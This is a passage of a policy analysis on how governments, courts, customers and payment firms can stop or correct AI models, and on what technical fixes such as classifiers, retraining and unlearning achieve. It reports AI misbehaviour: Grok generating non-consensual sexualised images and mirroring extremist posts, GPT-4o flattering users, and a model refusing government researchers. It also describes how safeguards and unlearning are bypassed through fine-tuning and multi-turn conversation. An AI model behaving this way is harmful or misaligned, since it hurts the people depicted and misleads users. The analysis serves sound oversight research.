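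The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill allows such an order only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

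Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the full text of the July version, under which an order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request and carries the burden of justifying the order.
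3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on new findings.

A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day and gets an answer 30 days later would be free of the provisional order on day 38, unless the secretary had issued a final order by then. At most, an order could last 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding to extend it.

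Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, fines would cancel out a $150 million gain in 15 days. Wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years, which probably matters more to an executive than any fine the company pays.

Each order would have to explain how the secretary will decide when to lift it. If the developer could remove the danger by correcting the model, the order would also have to describe the correction. Anthropic did not get such a description in June. The secretary could also effectively require a safeguard by restricting models that lack it, for example by forbidding a developer to offer a model without a classifier that blocks a certain kind of request.

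An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by training the model for a few more days and renaming it.

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so restrictions of the same length under this bill could end before any judge considered whether the secretary had been right to impose them. But Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

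In return, the emergency procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have stopped the June letter. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that diversion is a different ground. A developer would reply that the real fear was a catastrophic cyberattack, and a court would have to decide which reason was the substantial one.

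The sponsors may no longer be working on the same bill. Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would have overridden state rules on frontier safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The revision would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

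### Other proposals for stopping a model

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

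So the model would keep running until a judge had heard the government's case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would stop first. The difference in time may be small, because American judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day or so in urgent cases. The difference in proof is more important, because officials would have had to show a judge evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous and could not have relied on anonymous briefings, as they did in June. Anthropic benefits from this requirement, but so would any developer that a government wanted to punish for reasons other than safety.

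The main objection is that a judge, like a licensing agency, would have no agreed test to rely on. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would presumably bear the burden of proof, so it would tend to lose uncertain cases. A workable compromise might let Commerce stop a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would include civil penalties and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger", and would let states add stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Crowell & Moring note that Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate plan for government-led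 testing.

Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A developer could then be at fault even if it had followed its framework exactly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court.

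| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; revision outlined in November |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of similar size, from three listed causes | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline |
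| Senate draft | The federal government | A model judged unsafe | No text published by mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House |

The last of these would also require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This is useful because an emergency order achieves little if the company cannot obey it quickly.

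Most of these powers are meant for catastrophes. If a model leaked users' private messages or helped a stalker, the harm would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an emergency order. Regulators have more experience with harms of this kind, mostly under privacy, consumer protection and online safety laws that were not written with chatbots in mind.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act directly instead of deferring to another member state's regulator.

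In April the Garante published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make, most of them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step in which users confirmed their age.

Most of these changes were to the service around the model. An order may also require a result that engineers don't know how to produce. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them, but OpenAI said it was technically unable to do this and offered to delete the information instead.

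In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. Press reports in March 2026 said that a court in Rome had annulled it. By then OpenAI had replaced the 2023 models many times. The earlier order, which cut OpenAI off from a market of nearly 60 million people, got results in a month. The proceedings over the fine took nearly three years and seem to have produced no payment.

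### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required companies to destroy models. It reasons that a company should not keep what it built from data it obtained unlawfully.

In 2021 the FTC settled a case alleging that Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, from using the technology for surveillance for five years.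 Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had made from them.

Deletion is the most complete correction available, but two of these orders came late. Everalbum had already closed its app and become a face-recognition supplier called Paravision, which said its latest model did not use the app's photos. Rite Aid said it had stopped using its system more than three years earlier. The orders probably took little of value from either company, though they still mattered as a warning to others.

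None of the three cases involved a frontier model, for which deletion would be a far harsher penalty. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on a model and a thousandth of its training data was unlawful. That data's share of the cost would be about $500,000, but the developer has no reliable way to remove the data's influence from the weights, so a strict order would destroy the whole $500 million model. A court might well find that disproportionate. The FTC would then have to settle for a filter or a promise about the next model, or require the company to retrain the model without the data by a deadline.

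The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek penalties once the company breaks an order, so even a mild order has some value. The agency mostly learns about compliance from the company's own sworn statements, and a retained copy of a model is easy to hide.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

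Several governments acted within days of each other in January 2026:

- On 9 January X limited Grok's public image tools to paying subscribers. Critics replied that the company was now charging for abuse.
- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed on 11 January.
- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.
- On 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation. The same day, X said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for paying users or anyone else.
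- On 26 January the European Commission opened a case against X under its online platform law.

X changed its policy about three weeks after the abuse began and within five days of the first national block. The effect of any one government cannot be isolated, and X was also under public pressure. But the company had made a weaker change before the blocks and announced a much stronger one after them.

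Reuters then tested the fix. Nine of its reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to alter them in sexualised or humiliating ways, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With samples this small, the drop could easily be chance. Competing chatbots refused the same kind of request.

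Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of the images. xAI had apparently restricted the ability where it was most visible but left much of it available in private conversations, where regulators were less likely to see it. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, a few days before the reporters' second round of tests.

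## Lawsuits, purchasing and refusal of service

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that she said Grok had made of her. People who believe a known developer has harmed them can sue it without waiting for a regulator to act. Customers can switch to another supplier, and app stores and payment companies can refuse to serve the developer.

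### What a claimant needs

To collect damages from a developer, a claimant must identify a defendant and sue in a court with jurisdiction over it. Even when the defendant is obvious, the parties may disagree about which court should hear the case. xAI responded to St. Clair by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. The claimant must also show that the developer broke a legal duty, such as the duty not to sell a defective product, and that the breach caused the harm. The developer must also have enough money to pay.

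Causation is hard to prove in a lawsuit against a chatbot's developer. The harm usually comes when a person acts on the chatbot's answer, and that person may have had other reasons to act. The developer also holds the conversation logs and test results that would help settle the question.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's Product Liability Directive, will make some of this easier. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect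 or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

Under Article 8 of the directive, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stored or shipped the product can be liable. A claimant who can't identify any such company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within one month is itself liable (Poland Insight, *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled*).

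Suppose a shop in Kraków sells a talking toy with a chatbot inside, and a child is hurt after following its advice. The box shows only a brand name, so the parents write to the shop on 1 March. If the shop names a Dutch importer by 1 April, they can sue the importer, but if it has lost the invoice or ignores the letter, they can sue the shop. The shop could also name its wholesaler, and the parents would have to write again and wait up to another month. Online marketplaces face a similar rule, but according to Conventus Law only if an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader it controls, was supplying the product.

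This gives sellers a good reason to keep their suppliers' names and to avoid suppliers they can't trace. It doesn't help prove that the toy was defective. A shop that pays can try to recover the money from others in the supply chain, as the European Parliament's summary explains, but that won't help much if the shop never knew who they were.

Someone in Lyon who uses a foreign chatbot directly through its website may find no importer, representative or shop in the EU to claim from. EUbusiness reports that the new rules ensure a victim can always claim from a company in the EU, which seems optimistic for software.

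Other gaps in the directive are deliberate. Only people can claim compensation under it, so a hospital hacked by an AI agent would have to sue under another law. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and a developer may argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. Claimants will reply that they are complaining about the design of the system that produced the answer.

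### Suits over chatbots and teenagers

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. They asked for damages and for a court order requiring OpenAI to check users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm, and undergo outside audits.

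OpenAI said in a post the same day that it would soon introduce parental controls. On 2 September it promised them within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got round the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

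The timing suggests that the lawsuit hurried OpenAI, but doesn't prove it, because the company faced other pressure too. The day before the suit, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots on 11 September, and California's legislature was about to pass a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI wrote in its post that recent cases of people in crisis had led it to describe its plans earlier than it had intended. This is decent evidence that such cases affected the date of the announcement, but OpenAI may have built the controls anyway.

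OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says that he broke its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A court would have to decide whether a better-designed product would have prevented his death.

Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, has faced suits for longer:

- On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company announced new safety measures the same day, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line.
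- On 9 December two Texas families sued. Three days later the company described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.
- In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.
- On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.
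- In January 2026 court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with several families.

Character.AI made two announcements within three days of being sued. The timing looks like more than coincidence, but companies often hear about a lawsuit before it is filed and may hold back an announcement they had already planned. There is less reason to credit the suits alone for the ban on open-ended chats, which was by far the biggest change. It came a year after Garcia sued and one day after two senators introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, and the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The suits probably contributed by producing much of the evidence that reporters and regulators were asking about.

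Because the families settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the deaths. A settlement sets no precedent, and if its terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the developer promised to change anything.

States can also sue AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

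### Developers that cannot pay

Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Google has far more money than Character.AI, and a claimant gains little from beating a defendant that can't pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such a defendant also has too little reason to avoid causing harm in the first place.

Suppose a start-up has $100 million in assets, and its AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the start-up can lose no more than the $100 million it owns. The safeguard would reduce its expected loss from $1 million a year to $0.5 million, so the start-up would spend $20 million to save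 $0.5 million. A developer with $20 billion in assets would bear the whole loss, so it would buy the safeguard.

Shavell also concluded that such companies take on too much risky business in the first place. The start-up may profit from running its agents even if the world would be better off without them.

Insurance is the usual reply. An insurer that covered the whole accident would have to charge at least $100 million a year without the safeguard, or $50 million with it. The start-up would save $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the safeguard. It would still pay $70 million a year in all and might close if it couldn't earn that much, which could be the right result given the risk it creates.

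The start-up's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it would buy this policy only if the law required it. The insurer would also have to check that the safeguard was in place, since a flat premium gives the customer no reason to pay for one. The insurer then faces the same problem as the auditor, except that a careless insurer loses its own money.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks, because they have little data on AI accidents and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Nuclear power raised the same difficulty. The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since 1957, but Congress also capped their liability because insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

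In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way to deal with accidents too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. But juries would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and expert witnesses would disagree enormously. Ball's plan, by contrast, would reduce liability by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits.

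Victims suing the biggest developers may find it harder to establish a legal duty than to collect damages. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But if an agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, the developer may argue that no person intended the break-in, and American hacking law generally requires intent. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let victims sue both developers and operators of AI agents over hacking: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Victims could use a right to sue to recover large damages from OpenAI, but very little from a teenager running an open-weight agent at home.

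### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large customer can set conditions without any new law. The US Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified work. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it for use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these checks and a case in which Anthropic worked with its partners to make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's work, after a commercial version had refused some of the agency's prompts.

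In autumn 2025 the department used its position as a buyer to demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Their usage policy already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

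The department thought the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the subject, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. His concern is reasonable, but the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

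On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. Most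 of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its other sales, a threat that a buyer could not have made just by cancelling its own contract.

The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior official had told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That statement is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She struck down both the designation under one statute and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

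On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the one in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the government did not have to show malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on the danger to soldiers if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

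The majority's reading of the statute applies well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The government could call a developer a supply-chain risk for training a model to refuse certain requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a risk.

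On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed three pro-government rulings since 2018. In the meantime, the surviving designation lets the department order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, though they need not do so without a written instruction.

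Anthropic has kept its two limits despite the pressure. Canadian Lawyer, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands. But according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its systems for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Either the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for, or the contracts allow more than OpenAI's summary suggests.

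Proposals to use government purchasing for AI safety need to account for this case, because a government can withhold contracts to make a developer remove a safeguard as well as add one. It can use the same vetting, deadlines and threats for both purposes, and knowing exactly who the developer is helps equally with both. Lawmakers could partly protect against this by writing minimum safeguards into procurement law, so that officials could ask for more but not less.

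### Refusal of service

A developer also depends on companies that provide it with services. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) studies private parties that can prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign a company's accounts. App stores, payment companies and sites that host models can refuse to serve AI developers. Cloud providers can too, which is why Egan and Heim want them to check their customers.

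Kraakman thought the law should hold gatekeepers responsible only when ordinary penalties have failed to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act. They must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to stop it even when the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.

Payment companies can push a website to restrict the AI models it hosts. On Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, many users upload small add-on files that teach an existing model to draw a particular person. Some people used these files to make pornography of real women without their consent. In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on extreme content under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still dropped it in May. Civitai then banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. It said it had to do this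 to continue talks with new payment partners, and also pointed to new laws on such images.

The causal evidence is better here than in the chatbot cases, because the company itself named the condition its payment partners had set. The payment partners also got a result that would have been hard to get in court. A woman suing over one of these files would first have had to find out who uploaded it, whereas the payment companies only had to know who ran the site.

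The ban removed more models than was necessary to stop the abuse, and uploaders of harmless models could not challenge a payment company's policy in court. The ban also failed Kraakman's test about other suppliers. In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

Gatekeepers may also be slower to act against a large company. On 9 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X fixed the problem. Both stores had rules against such content, but both kept the apps. Removing X would have angered millions of users and its owner, one of the richest men in the world, whereas removing a small "undressing" app has no such consequences.

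## What a developer can change, and how the change is checked

In January 2026, under pressure from several governments, xAI announced that it had fixed Grok. Reuters reporters then found the chatbot still making sexualised images in private conversations. To get a better result, an authority has to know what engineers can change, how long each change takes and how to check whether they have made it.

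### From switching a model off to building a new one

The times below come from public cases where there are any. Those for the last three corrections are estimates.

| Correction | Time | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting access | Hours | Who can use the model | The model itself |
| Changing the standing instructions | Hours | Behaviour in most conversations | Tendencies in the weights |
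| Returning to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the faulty update introduced | Faults the earlier version shares |
| Adding or retraining a classifier | Two weeks or more | Which requests get an answer | The ability behind the block |
| Further training | Weeks to months | Typical behaviour | Rare failures and most underlying knowledge |
| Removing learned knowledge | Weeks to months | Answers to direct questions | Traces that an attacker may recover |
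| Retraining from scratch | Many months | What the model learns in the first place | The ability to use information in a prompt |

Cutting access to a model is the fastest change a developer can make because nobody has to understand the fault first. Anthropic cut access in one evening in June 2026, but harmless users lost the models too.

An engineer can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. This takes almost no effort and works best when the instructions caused the fault. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code and accidentally gave Grok old instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, as The Decoder reported. Grok began to mirror extremist posts on X. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company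 then removed the instructions and published the new prompt.

By 15 July xAI had also used new instructions to address a fault that did not come from the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a subject, the model sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinion (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). New instructions can suppress such a learned tendency, but it stays in the weights and may reappear in a conversation that the instructions do not cover.

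In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night, engineers gave the model new instructions through its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

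Restoring an old version removes the good parts of an update along with the bad. OpenAI had also meant its update to make better use of memory and fresher data. A developer also needs a sound version to return to, and it has none if every version since launch can help with a cyberattack.

A classifier can block one kind of request without changing the model. Tightening an existing classifier can be quick, since engineers may only have to lower the score at which it blocks. Teaching it to tell similar requests apart takes longer. Anthropic needed up to 18 days for the classifier that preceded Fable 5's return, and "several weeks" for a more precise biology classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). For the second classifier, staff rewrote the rules on forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and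 checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

Classifiers used to need a lot of compute. Anthropic's first published system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but Anthropic says it increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a newer design, which screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites Anthropic's estimate that this adds about 1% to compute use. Monitoring agents still takes a lot of compute. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which the company says requires significant compute.

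### What a compelled classifier costs users

As a hypothetical example, a regulator orders a developer to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Of 10 million requests, 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- It stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10.
- It blocks 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests.

The classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops. It is accurate, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate affects many people.

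If the regulator then demands that the classifier catch 99.9% of malicious requests, engineers might have to let it wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. The classifier would stop nine more malicious requests and block about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each additional malicious request stopped. That many wrongful blocks might be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but would be absurd to prevent spam.

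Real classifiers can do much better than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. At that rate, the classifier in the example would block about 5,000 harmless requests. But an average over all traffic hides differences between users. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost every biology question, so biologists lost most of the model's value, though users such as novelists may not have noticed. Anthropic says its August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers the block.

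A developer can reduce wrongful blocks by building a better classifier or by relaxing the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users search for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them. An authority should ask how much of such an improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser rule. It should also set limits on both wrongful blocks and failures to block, as China's test standard does, since a developer that only has to stop malicious requests can comply by blocking an entire subject.

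### Why an order cannot guarantee a disposition

A developer has to train the model further to change its own tendencies, because a classifier does not affect them. Engineers have the model answer many prompts, score the answers with several reward signals, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They choose the signals and how much each counts, but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line.

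For the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could not fix the problem by deleting an instruction to flatter, because nobody had written one.

A regulator could order OpenAI to stop using the ratings as a reward, and inspectors could check that it had. The regulator could also order a measured result, for example that the model endorse a user's false claim in fewer than 2% of 5,000 test conversations. But an order that the model always be honest would require a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency in every situation. No known training method guarantees one, and no finite number of tests could confirm one. Similarly, Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any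 model fully robust against attempts to bypass its safeguards.

An order that requires a measured result can fail if the right test is missing. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. If a regulator had required the update to pass every test OpenAI then used, it would have passed. An order that requires a specific measure can also fail, because a developer may carry it out exactly without fixing the fault. A sensible order would require a specific measure immediately and a measured result by a later date.

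That date has to allow time for training and testing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, about one every ten weeks. A developer could probably move faster under an order, but it would have less time to notice side effects.

### Removing knowledge

Further training can make a model refuse questions about making a virus more infectious, but the information may remain in the model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove it. In one common method, engineers train the model on the unwanted text with the goal reversed, so that it becomes worse at predicting that text. They also train it on other text to protect its remaining abilities. This method is much cheaper than building a new model.

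Unlearning often only hides knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that models which seemed to have forgotten something in single-question tests could often recover it during a conversation, for example when correcting themselves. Stronger unlearning looked more durable, but often only made the model's behaviour rigid. This matters even for closed models, since any customer can hold a conversation with them.

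*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who have a model's weights can consistently undo existing protections, including trained refusals, within several hundred steps of further training, and often within a few dozen. Each step adjusts the weights slightly. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining models that handle both images and text on similar material quickly restored what they had been made to forget.

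A developer might restore unlearned knowledge by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the structure of sentences, as a hidden cause of unlearning failures. Training text on a harmless subject may therefore restore the knowledge if its sentences have the right structure, so an authority should repeat its tests after routine updates.

The effects of newer unlearning methods seem to last longer. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget 10% of a dataset, then retrained them on a random tenth of the forgotten material. For every unlearning technique tested, models recovered less when the paper's new way of updating the weights was used. The best models stayed close to one that had never seen the material. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker could retrain for longer or on more of the material.

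Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is even more durable. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to dangerous biology before training models from scratch, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

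Their models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. An attack that combined supplied information with retraining defeated every defence the researchers tested. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights. Each took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than 1/4,000 of New York's threshold. A frontier model might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remained.

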